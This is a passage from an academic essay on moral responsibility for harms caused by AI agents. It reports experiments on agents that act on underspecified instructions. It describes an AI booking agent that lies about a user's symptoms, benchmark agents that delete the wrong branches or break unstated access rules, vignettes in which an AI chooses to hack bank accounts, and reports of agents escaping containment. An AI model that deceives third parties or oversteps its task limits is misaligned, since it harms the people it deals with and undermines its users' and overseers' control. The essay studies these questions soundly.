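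### What people can still answer for

Many people reply that someone always chose to delegate. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) compares today's systems with imagined and mechanical helpers such as the Golem, a clay servant in Jewish legend, and places responsibility "unambiguously" with the people and institutions that delegate. Ruth did choose to use the agent, freely and knowingly. But someone who hires a well-reviewed plumber also chooses to delegate, and usually isn't to blame if he floods the flat below. Delegating is wrong only if the choice of helper or the instructions were careless, so the reply is incomplete without an account of how much care Ruth owed.

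She may have owed more care if she knew there was a risk. Armies apply this reasoning to the autonomous weapons they already use. Sparrow finds it odd to treat a "smart" weapon, which armies value for its reliability, like a stray shell. But an officer who sends a reliable weapon still knows there is a risk if it occasionally picks the wrong target. Taking a known risk is blameworthy only if the risk is unreasonable. Careful drivers know that driving sometimes kills people, for example, but they aren't blameworthy just for driving. If everyone takes only reasonable risks and somebody still gets hurt, the culpability gap remains.

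Ruth could also have stayed and watched. Failing to supervise is an ordinary fault when supervision is practical, and Nyholm's account of driverless cars relies on such supervision. But Matthias is right that people often use these systems because they can't supervise them or don't want to spend the time. A user who has to watch the agent fill in every box might as well fill them in herself. The harness could avoid this by pausing only when the agent is about to state something about the user's health that the user never told it. Ruth couldn't have added that check to someone else's product, so the charge of poor supervision applies partly to the developer.

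People may also become responsible by accepting a role. Danaher considers the proposal that senior managers should answer for their company's robots as military commanders answer for their troops. If the rule is public in advance, managers know what they are taking on and have a reason to be careful, for instance by building in a way to shut the robot down. A role like this makes it fair to demand an explanation, an apology or compensation, but it is less clear that it makes anyone deserve punishment. A minister who resigns over a mistake in an office she has never visited takes responsibility for it but may not be guilty of anything. Roles can therefore close gaps in accountability and still leave the retribution gap open.

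Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the gap exists. He thinks the argument for it relies on too narrow an idea of responsibility. Holding people responsible includes attributing conduct to them, asking them for reasons and holding them to account, and one of these can be appropriate when another isn't. For example, the developer can explain why it released the agent even if nobody intended the lie.

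This is a good answer to anyone who thinks responsibility vanishes altogether, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci start from the same variety of kinds of responsibility and find more gaps. The disagreement is partly about whether one kind can substitute for another. An explanation from the company may satisfy the man's doctor, who wants to prevent a repeat, but leave his family as angry as before.

### The system as the responsible party

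Using the company as his model, List rejects the gap argument's fourth premise, or at least denies that it must always hold. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), he argues that some organised groups can bear responsibility beyond that of their members.

List's example in *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021) is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. List thinks that treating the company itself as responsible could have filled this gap. He holds that members are responsible for a group's act only to the extent that they played a relevant role, by knowingly carrying it out, authorising it or designing the organisation. He argues that an AI system with enough autonomy is likewise a new agent, and that its makers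 and users aren't automatically responsible for everything it does.

List uses the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap. A gap exists when something that can act but doesn't count as responsible does harm, nobody else is fully responsible for the harm, and a normal person who did the same thing would have been responsible. Ruth's case may fit, since a human assistant who ticked "severe pain" would clearly be to blame.

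The comparison with companies has a practical weakness. A court can fine a company or withdraw its licence, and its directors can change its procedures to avoid another fine. Ruth's agent has no money or licence, so the developer would end up paying any fine. Danaher adds that penalties on companies alone often leave people unsatisfied, as after the 2008 financial crisis, when many wanted individual bankers punished. Sparrow's requirement that whoever is punished be able to suffer would rule out punishing the agent, but also the ferry company, which can't suffer either. Anyone who accepts corporate punishment therefore needs a different reason to exclude machines.

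The idea of a shortfall is also open to question because it assumes that a harm calls for a certain amount of blame, which somebody must bear. A driver who glances at the radio for a second and hits a cyclist may deserve little or no more blame than one who glances and hits nobody. If so, blame can look too small for the harm without any of it being missing.

According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, he also proposes allowing autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or an agreement transfers liability for what it does. The reply objects that building moral AI is too demanding a requirement, and that transfer agreements work only where there are already good grounds for holding a group responsible.

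### Blame that lands in the wrong place

Even if someone is clearly responsible, somebody else can get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents in automated systems and the news coverage of them. She compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but the operator protects the system's reputation by taking the blame for behaviour they had little control over.

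Ruth could easily end up in this position, because the form carries her name. So could a receptionist at the clinic who saw the booking and didn't ring to check, even if the clinic allows her only thirty seconds per booking.

Organisations can also use a system to hide their own part in a decision. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this agency laundering in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). An organisation hands a task to a technology and then uses the technology to avoid accounting for a bad result. Their cases include the use of algorithms to evaluate schoolteachers. A school district would launder its agency if it dismissed a teacher over a low score and answered her questions by saying that the software had produced the score. The district chose the software and decided what a low score would mean.

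Neither of these is a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, since somebody is to blame in both. Outsiders can find it hard to tell such cases from a real gap. The developer of Ruth's agent might claim that nobody could have foreseen the false answer. This could be true, or the developer could be withholding test results that show dozens of similar answers. Anyone deciding whether there is a gap would need to see the developer's test results.

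### Responsibility for accepting what one receives

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, offers a general rule. The rule is older than the paper, which applied it to AI agents in August 2026, after reports that some had escaped their containment and gained unauthorised access. It comes from Promise Theory, a way of describing systems made of independent parts, in which each part can make promises only about its own behaviour. Burgess compares sending a request to throwing a ball. The thrower can't make anyone catch it, so whoever catches it is responsible for doing so. He calls this the downstream principle. By "AI agent" he means the software that coordinates the model and its tools, which is roughly the harness. In Ruth's case, his principle works out like this:

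1. The harness is responsible for accepting Ruth's request.
2. The model is responsible for responding to the harness's prompt.
3. The harness is responsible for acting on the model's suggestion to tick "severe pain", however bad the suggestion is.
4. The clinic's booking system is responsible for accepting the form and giving her the slot.
5. Ruth has "the final responsibility" for using the whole chain.

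Burgess also gives the AI agent ultimate responsibility for protecting the user and remedying any harm to third parties, and gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility for the agent. Three parties therefore have ultimate responsibility, and the principle doesn't specify how to divide the blame among them. He says that terms and conditions transfer responsibility for safe use to the user, except for serious bugs, although he admits that people often agree to them with little thought.

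The third step is useful because it identifies a point where the software could have refused. But as a rule about blame, the principle is too strict on users. The freedom to refuse protects people only if they know what they are accepting, and Ruth saw only an appointment. The principle is also too strict on the people the agent deceives. The clinic comes after the lie in the chain of events, so under the principle it is responsible for believing the lie. That is true in a causal sense, as it is of a shopkeeper who accepts a forged banknote, but the shopkeeper's part doesn't reduce the forger's blame.

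Burgess is mainly concerned with causal responsibility, and he accepts that negligence anywhere in the chain could shift the blame. Used this way, the principle is a reasonable guide to who could have stopped the harm. It becomes unfair if a company uses it to argue that a user must pay because they could have refused.

### Ruth's booking with more and less warning

Now suppose that Ruth's words, the lunch, the false answer and the man's abscess all stay the same, and only what she could have foreseen changes:

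- **No warning.** She has used the agent for a year without seeing it invent anything, and no review mentions the problem.
- **A buried warning.** One sentence in forty pages of terms mentions that the agent may submit inaccurate information.
- **A clear warning.** A notice she read when she installed it advised her to check medical forms, because the agent sometimes makes up symptoms.
- **Experience.** Last month it got her an early physiotherapy appointment by claiming she couldn't walk. She noticed, was amused, and went.

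If Ruth had no warning, she isn't to blame, because she delegated an ordinary task to something that seemed reliable. But there may still be no responsibility gap, since the developer may have known more than she did. If the developer's tests showed that the agent invented symptoms on one form in 200, and it released the agent without a check, the developer is to blame. If thorough tests showed no invented symptoms and nobody skipped a reasonable precaution, then nobody is to blame, as when a well-built bridge collapses, and Matthias's gap is real.

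The sentence buried in the terms matters mainly on Burgess's account, where accepting the terms transfers responsibility for safe use. Ruth could have foreseen the lie only by reading all forty pages, and even then "inaccurate information" might mean a misspelt street name. A company that relied on that sentence to avoid explaining what its product did would come close to agency laundering.

After a clear warning, Ruth was careless to go to lunch without telling the agent to leave the symptoms blank. Danaher doesn't think ordinary negligence deserves retributive punishment, but the man could reasonably resent what she did, and she owes him an apology.

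In the last version Ruth was reckless. She knew the agent might lie to get her an appointment, she could have prevented it with one more sentence, and she stood to gain from saying nothing. She still didn't choose the false answer, but recklessness is enough for serious blame on Danaher's account. Her recklessness doesn't excuse the developer. If the developer released the agent untested, it was equally careless in all four versions, whatever Ruth knew.

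## Experiments on how AI agents handle missing instructions

Ruth's agent could have messaged her when it found no free check-ups. Researchers can measure how often AI agents ask in such cases, and how often they fill the gap themselves, by deliberately leaving out part of an instruction. Two large benchmarks from 2026 do this. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them.

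### One job in 32 versions

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 kinds of software-operations job, such as deleting old files, undoing a release or silencing an alarm. They modelled the jobs on documented incidents, security flaws and the known behaviour of tools, and they cite the deletion of PocketOS's production database as a recent example of what can go wrong. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each job, 2,208 in all, varying how clearly it states the intended action (four levels), how precisely it identifies the target (four levels) and how far the consequences would reach (two levels). The computer environment and the correct action stay the same across all versions of a job.

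One of the 69 jobs is deleting stale branches. A branch is a separate line of work within a software project, and it goes stale when nobody has touched it for a while. Suppose a project has four old branches and the user wants to delete only one, called login-test. The wording below is invented to illustrate the design:

| What changes | Instruction | What the agent has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Delete the branch login-test in the practice project." | Only how to do it |
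| Target | "Delete the old branch in the practice project." | Which of the four to delete |
| Intent | "The branch login-test in the practice project needs sorting out." | Whether to delete it, merge it or rename it |
| Reach | "Delete the branch login-test in the live project." | Nothing new, but a mistake would affect other people |
| All three | "The old branch in the live project needs sorting out." | What to do and to which branch, with more at stake |

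In every version, the correct action is to delete login-test and leave everything else alone. An agent that deletes a colleague's branch has chosen the wrong target. If it deletes all the old branches with one broad command, it has removed login-test but gone beyond the scope of the job. A program scores each run by comparing the environment before and after.

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness, with permission prompts switched off. The agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs, but its results table shows that they exclude runs in which the agent asked a question or stopped without acting. Across all scored runs, the range is 27.0 to 46.3%.

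| Harness and model | Correct, nothing more | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of runs with action | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

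Which system looks worst depends on whether oversteps are counted as a share of all runs or only of runs in which the system acted. DeepSeek-v4 overstepped most often across all runs, mainly because it acted in 83% of them and almost never asked. When it acted, it was about as accurate as most of the other systems.

Unclear targets reduced accuracy the most. Among runs in which the agent acted, it took the correct action and did nothing else in 67.9% when the instruction named the target exactly, but in only 8.6% when the target was vaguest. With the vaguest targets, it acted on a wrong object in 75.1%. Vague intent had a smaller effect, lowering the correct share from 50.9% to 29.4%. An agent that knows which branch the user means can often work out from context what to do with it, but an agent that knows it should delete a branch can't tell from that alone which one.

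Describing higher stakes in the instruction made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when it described a contained setting and 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. The comparison has only two levels, and only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected the project found the same files either way. Still, a careful contractor who was told a system was live would probably slow down. Agents overstepped most on jobs that affect shared systems. They exceeded the scope in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with at most 37.6% in any other area.

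One possible explanation is that models know about dangers but don't apply that knowledge while working. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, using older models, mostly from 2024. The models recognised risky actions described in general terms more than 98% of the time, but behaved safely in fewer than 26% of cases when they had to continue the task themselves. The second figure overstates how dangerous they were, because the researchers chose cases from runs in which an agent had already done something risky. When another copy of the model reviewed each proposed action, the share of cases in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved safely rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, so it had much of the knowledge it needed.

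### Missing goals and missing limits

UnderSpecBench leaves out what the user wants done and to what. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out what the user wants the agent *not* to do. It adapts 48 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, transcribing audio and setting permissions on a folder. Each task has one version with complete instructions and six in which the goal, the context (which files or sources to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not open or change) are either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each run in four harnesses, attempted all seven versions three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

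Huang and colleagues scored completion and compliance separately. A run is complete if the agent did the required work, and compliant if it broke none of the rules in the full version, including rules it never saw.

| Instruction | Completed | Compliant | Both | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
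| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

On average, gaps in the goal cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Gaps in the constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0 points. Users who forget to state the goal will usually notice because the work doesn't get done, but if they forget to state a limit, they get finished work and may never learn how the agent produced it. In one task, a DeepSeek model wrote byte-for-byte identical reports on website traffic in twelve runs, but broke an access rule in five of those runs.

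Low completion is not always a fault, since an agent that stops to ask what the user wants has not completed the task either. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have been worth. For each run they calculated

$$J^{\text{clar}}=(1-C)\,J+C\,F$$

Here $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it didn't, and $C$ is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't. $F$ is the success rate of the same model and harness on the same task with complete instructions. So each run is scored as $J$ unless the agent asked a question, in which case it is scored as $F$. For example, suppose an agent fails all three runs of a task whose goal is missing, but asks a question in one of them. If it succeeded in two of its three runs with complete instructions, its estimated success rate rises from zero to (2/3 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 22%.

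On this estimate, answering agents' questions would raise the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, and only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. Answers about constraints would be useful, but agents asked in only 4.9% of those runs. An agent that sees no obstacle has little reason to ask whether there is a rule.

The estimate tends to overstate the value of the questions the agents asked. It assumes that the user's answer supplies everything that was missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. It also ignores any rule the agent broke before asking. But it covers only those questions, so it doesn't show how much agents could gain by asking more often.

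### When agents ask

Some researchers answer the agent's questions, usually by having another language model play the user. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from 285 versions of longer tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the full task. In one group of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve every task within three attempts when the instructions were complete. It solved 47% when information was missing and 78% when it could also question the simulated user.

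Models differ widely in how often they ask clarifying questions. Across three sets of tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 to 97% of trials and Gemini 3 Flash in 0 to 50%. GPT-5.2 gained the most from its questions on two of the three sets, but it also asked many that weren't needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of one group of coding tasks with incomplete instructions. It consulted the simulated user in 11% of those trials and gained nothing from it.

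Asking more often is not the same as asking well. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, introduced a benchmark called ClarifyBench. On its ambiguous requests, GPT-4o with a simple tool for asking questions asked 2.68 per request and still got only 42.9% of its commands right. It asked nearly as many, 2.15, when the request already contained everything it needed. Their alternative lists the commands the user might have meant and values a question, $q$, by how much the answer should improve the best guess:

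$$\mathrm{EVPI}(q)=\mathbb E_r\Big[\max_c \pi_c(r)\Big]-\max_c \pi_c$$

In this formula, $\pi_c$ is the probability that command $c$ is the right one, and $\pi_c(r)$ is that probability after the user gives answer $r$. Suppose a reorder could mean either of two brands in either of two pack sizes, all equally likely. The best guess is right 25% of the time. Asking about the brand leaves two possibilities and raises this to 50%, so the question has a value of 0.25. The agent asks the question if this value, minus a penalty for repetition, is high enough. With this method, GPT-4o got 59.7% of its commands right and asked only 1.39 questions on average. But like a count of bits, the formula doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be.

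*Ask or Assume* uses one part of the system to look for gaps and another to write the code. On coding tasks with information removed, it solved 69.4%, more than a single agent using the same model. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which simulates apps such as Amazon and Spotify, also tests whether agents seek approval before costly steps and tell the user when a request is impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 48.6% of the benchmark's 516 tasks. In *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), ten chat models consistently asked too few questions, though that benchmark covers conversation, not tool use.

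Models seem to notice missing information more easily than vague information. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the reference sometimes made them ask. In AM-Bench, agents asked questions in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing and 13.2% when it was ambiguous. But in UnderSpecBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 63.1% of runs at the third level of vagueness about intent and only 49.6% at the fourth and vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent something definite to ask about, while a very vague intention does not.

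The harness also affects how often a model asks the user questions. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's Codex harness and in 10.5% under OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness gives the model an explicit way to ask the user, but they didn't test this. The extra questions didn't make the model safer, as it overstepped in about 32% of runs under both harnesses. It also got the job right less often under Codex. The questions seem to have replaced correct actions and inconclusive analysis more than mistakes.

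No single harness made every model ask more often. In AM-Bench, models asked in an average of 26.6% of runs under a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% under the other three. A few models accounted for most of that difference. DeepSeek's Pro model asked in 47.3% of runs under NullClaw and 3.0% under a harness called OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often under NullClaw (10.5%) than under OpenClaw (19.4%).

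A single added note can change how often a model asks the user questions. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer questions, it asked 266 in 300 trials. When they told it that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 and gained less from the answers. In commercial products, the company often writes notes like these, and the user never sees them. Developers can also train models to ask more or less often, so the exact rates from these experiments, which used models from 2024 to mid-2026, will soon be out of date.

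### Judging an agent by a rule it never saw

UnderSpecBench and AM-Bench both compare an agent's actions with a full version of the task that the agent didn't have. This is reasonable for measuring how often users would get something they didn't want, but less so for measuring the agent's mistakes.

In one AM-Bench task, the agent has to find three possible times for a customer meeting and draft an invitation. The complete instruction forbids opening protected profiles or "validation packets", and the description of the packet tool warns that it exposes credentials and isn't needed. The version with missing constraints omits the ban and the warning, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful" before finishing. If the agent opens the packet, as this instruction suggests, the scoring program records a violation.

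That error came from the instruction rather than the agent. A new employee given the same instruction would probably have opened the packet too. The guidelines for writing these versions allow such encouragement, so it probably affected other tasks too. The 73-point drop in compliance therefore includes violations of limits that a careful worker might have inferred and of limits that the instruction encouraged the agent to cross.

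The vague targets in UnderSpecBench are a fairer test because the agent can discover that the instruction is ambiguous. If a user asks it to delete "the old branch" and there are four, the agent can list them and see that the phrase doesn't identify one. If it deletes one anyway, the error is the agent's, even though the user was careless. The scoring of vague intentions is more questionable. If the user says that login-test "needs sorting out", merging it may be a sensible response, but the scoring program accepts only deletion. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may occasionally do something defensible and get no credit for it.

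Whether an agent errs by breaking an unstated limit depends largely on what it could have found out before acting. If a saved payment card carries the employer's name, an assistant that charges it to buy toilet paper has missed something it could have checked. If the user is boycotting a manufacturer but has never mentioned it, buying that brand is a consequence of the instruction. An agent should also apply common knowledge, since nobody should have to tell it not to delete a colleague's work. The more harmful and permanent a step would be, the more checking an agent should do first. "Error" here means falling short of a standard for good work, so even Keshet could accept that an agent makes errors, as long as this doesn't imply that it deserves blame.

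Benchmark designers can remove some of the unfair cases. Pu and colleagues ran agents several times on each incomplete instruction and discarded any instruction that had become a different but valid task. For example, if the age range is removed from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34", an agent that lists all users has done what the user asked. In one of their sources, 18 of 233 candidate instructions failed this check. A similar check might well have removed the meeting task from AM-Bench.

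*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) scores only the agent's decision to ask, which avoids comparing purchases with a hidden wish. Its shopping test removes details such as "black" or "leather" from half the requests, and the agent should ask only in those cases. But this treats every missing detail as worth a question, when someone who orders toilet paper without mentioning a colour would usually rather not be asked about it.

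### Who settled the step

Controlled experiments are good evidence about what determined a step, because researchers can change one thing at a time. For example, if a user tells an agent to delete the branch login-test, the instruction determines which branch it should delete. If the user says "the old branch" instead and four branches fit that description, the choice among them depends on the model, the harness and the contents of the project.

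The experiments also show that both the model and the harness affect how often an agent asks the user. In the same harness, with the same instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. For Codex-5.1-mini, changing the harness alone tripled the rate. So companies shape the means, as Nyholm argued about driverless cars, and also help determine how much of the choice of means is left to the user. A company whose product rarely asks therefore has a weak case for claiming that the user chose whatever the product did.

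These results are averages, so they don't show what determined a given step in a single run. To find out why an agent deleted the wrong branch, for example, investigators would need to rerun the same job many times, changing the wording, the model and the harness one at a time.

These results don't show that the system acted in the philosopher's sense. If there were four old branches and only one was the right target, a ten-line script that deleted one at random would be wrong 75% of the time, almost the same rate as the agents with the vaguest targets. The agents probably weren't choosing at random, but the scoring program would give the script and an agent the same marks for the same deletions, because it only checks which files are gone. Davidson would want to know whether a belief and a desire caused the deletion, and Frankfurt would want to know whose guidance it was under. The word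 "guessing" in the title of Ji and colleagues' paper suggests an agent that has doubts and goes ahead anyway, which the deletions alone can't establish.

Asking for missing information doesn't prove that a system is an agent either. Few philosophers would call a web form an agent, though a form can also ask for a missing postcode and won't submit until the customer enters it.

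## Experiments on whom people blame and how they delegate

A scoring program can record that an AI agent deleted the wrong branch, but only people can decide who is to blame. Some experiments give people short stories in which an AI system causes harm and ask whom they blame. Others have people delegate a task, then measure what they ask for or whether the result feels like their own doing.

### Who chose the harmful means

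*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies that used versions of one story. In Study 1, a user, Henry Brown, asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself that the best way is to hack into bank accounts, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

Fifty participants rated Henry and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100, so the two ratings didn't have to add up to 100. They rated the AI as more of a cause than Henry (80.4 against 42.2), more blameworthy (78.4 against 45) and better able to foresee the outcome (67.9 against 38.1). Of the explanations they gave for their ratings, 26% mentioned what each party intended or could foresee, 20% autonomy, and 18% that someone had broken a norm.

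The later studies changed who chose the hacking, who carried it out and who else was involved. The table gives the average blame ratings.

| Study | What happens | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Henry asks for money; the AI chooses hacking | 45 | 78 | – |
| 2 | Henry tells the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | – |
| 2 | Henry asks for money; the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | – |
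| 2 | The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | – |
| 3 | The AI tells Henry to hack the bank, and he does | 87 | 57 | – |
| 3 | The AI tells Henry to make money; he chooses hacking | 94 | 26 | – |
| 4 | Henry tells the AI to hack the bank | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| 4 | Henry asks for money; the AI chooses hacking | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| 5 | Henry tells the AI to hack the bank | 93 | Model 48, tool 50 | – |
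| 5 | Henry asks for money; the AI chooses hacking | 28 | Model 70, tool 79 | – |

The ranking reverses when Henry specifies the harmful means. The AI does the hacking in every version of Study 2, but participants blamed Henry far more when he had told it to hack. They also rated him as more of a cause (82 against 62). This roughly fits Hart and Honoré's rule about free and informed acts. The AI's hacking does little to weaken the link between Henry and the loss when he ordered it, but weakens it considerably when the AI chose it, though even then Henry gets a rating of about 50.

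Some participants may have chosen 50, the middle of the scale, to say that they weren't sure rather than to assign blame. In the third version of Study 2, Henry mentions that he would like to fund a political campaign but doesn't ask for anything, and the AI concludes that money would increase its own influence. It is hard to see what Henry did wrong, yet participants blamed him almost as much as when he asked for money.

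Study 3 swaps the roles and finds that participants blamed a person more than an AI in the same position. A person who gave the vague instruction received a blame rating of 50, compared with 26 for an AI. A person who chose hacking received 94, compared with 74 for an AI. People also received more blame than AIs when the instruction named the hacking, both for giving the instruction and for carrying it out. So participants blamed the AI more than Henry in Study 1 because of what it did in the story.

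Study 4 adds the company that developed the AI. In the case where Henry orders the hack, the developer already knows from its own tests that the system can suggest ways to attack banks, and has released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the case where the AI chooses the hack, the developer has failed to run adequate tests, and Henry has gone grocery shopping and left the system unsupervised. Participants blamed the developer heavily in both cases. When the AI chose the hack, they blamed the developer more than the AI, and leaving the system unsupervised doesn't seem to have added much to Henry's blame.

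Carro and Lagnado think this counts against the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI picks the means. But Matthias's argument is about harm that happens even though everyone took proper care, which the developer in these stories never does. A version with a careful developer would test his argument better.

The story in Study 5 splits the AI into a language model that plans the hack and an "agentic tool" that carries it out. When the AI chose the means, participants blamed the tool somewhat more than the model. Henry's rating was only 28, although he acted exactly as he had in Study 1.

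Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a developer or splitting the AI into two components reduces the blame on the user, Henry. They compare Studies 4 and 5 with Study 2, where Henry's blame rating was 50. However, they recruited the groups separately, and the story in Study 2 mentioned Henry's political ambitions, which the later stories left out. Study 1 also left them out, and his rating there was 45. Compared with that rating, the drop to 36 with a developer is modest, while the drop to 28 with two AI components is harder to dismiss.

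The wording of the stories also explains part of the results. Participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", and, in the versions where Henry orders the hack, that he was "a malicious user". They didn't have to work out from a log whether anything had made a decision. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* acknowledges a similar difficulty. Its participants rated responsibility for a legal decision on a scale from 1 to 7. As the AI's part in the story grew, its rating rose from 2.0 to 4.8 and the human's fell from 5.6 to 3.9. But the stories themselves described how much authority the human had, so it isn't surprising that ratings of the human's control fell too.

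### When jurors can't blame the AI

A participant in an experiment can give an AI 78 points of blame without anyone having to pay, but in an American court somebody has to pay, and it can't be the AI because it is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the AI's share of the fault when jurors can no longer assign any to the AI. They recruited 199 people in the United States as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four stories, each involving a loss of $100,000. They first taught the jurors a simplified legal test, under which conduct counts as fault only if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable.

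One of the stories is a clear case of an unspecified step. A restaurant owner shares a server with his neighbour, who sells electronics online. He gives an AI system the password and types, "Fix my restaurant's website; it has been slow all week!" The system finds that the server is full, assumes that order records more than a week old no longer matter, and deletes them without asking. Most of them belong to the neighbour, who had set up the server himself, had not labelled the files, and had ignored two emails recommending backups.

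The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both stories, 36% gave the AI a share in at least one. Jurors gave it a share in 37% of answers about the deleted records, but in fewer than 10% of answers about a story in which the AI gave safe dietary advice and the user added a dangerous suggestion.

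Most jurors assigned no fault to a system that had deleted a business's records on a guess. This result differs greatly from the ratings in Carro and Lagnado's studies. The stories were different, and these jurors also had to apply a legal test and divide a fixed total of fault. Those who did blame the AI gave different reasons. One assigned it 65% because it had deleted important data without checking with anyone. Another assigned it 35% but added that it could delete only what the deployer's settings allowed. Blaming the AI was only weakly correlated with thinking that AI systems can plan (0.12) or feel pain (0.11), and neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

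Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Three jurors who had started with identical answers to a story about a leaked manuscript went different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
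| Second answer, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Juror B kept the shares of the deployer, the user and the victim in the same proportions as before. Juror C increased the victim's and user's shares and reduced the deployer's. In a state that reduces compensation by the victim's own share of fault, the victim, who wrote the manuscript, could recover up to $90,000 under A's answer and $75,000 under C's.

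Nguyen and colleagues call the movement of the AI's share to the victim or the user "blame leakage", and they measure it in two ways:

$$L_{\text{abs}}=\Delta_V+\Delta_U \qquad\qquad L_{\text{prop}}=\Delta_V+\Delta_U-\frac{a\,(s_V+s_U)}{100-a}$$

Here $\Delta_V$ and $\Delta_U$ are the changes in the victim's and user's shares, $s_V$ and $s_U$ are their initial shares, and $a$ is the AI's initial share. The first measure counts anything the victim and user gain. The second subtracts what they would have gained if the juror had kept everyone in proportion. Juror B scores 8 on the first measure and about zero on the second, while juror C scores 25 and about 17.

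Allowing for small differences, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%) by the first measure, and in 26 of 95 (27%) by the second. The first measure rests on the assumption that the deployer should take over all of the AI's fault, as an employer answers for an employee. Nguyen and colleagues give arguments for that assumption but don't commit to it. The second figure better reflects how often jurors blamed somebody new. It may still be a little high, because some jurors may simply have changed their minds, and no group divided the fault twice with the AI left on the list for comparison. One juror who didn't leak any blame wrote that if a machine can't be held accountable, "then its creator should bear the burden".

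In the last round, some jurors learned a rule under which a small change in the percentages would make a large difference to the money. One such rule lets the victim collect everything from any defendant who bears a majority of the fault. These jurors changed an answer enough to cross the threshold in only 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned rules without a threshold. Those who crossed it didn't mention the money. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, and justified this by assuming that the deployer had reassured the user about data safety, which was not in the story.

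### Leaving the cheating unsaid

Henry and the restaurant owner wanted nothing improper, but other people might be glad to have a machine cheat for them as long as they didn't have to ask. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with the die-roll task, a standard measure of honesty. A participant watches ten rolls of a die and reports each result, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

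In the first study, 597 people made their reports in one of four ways:

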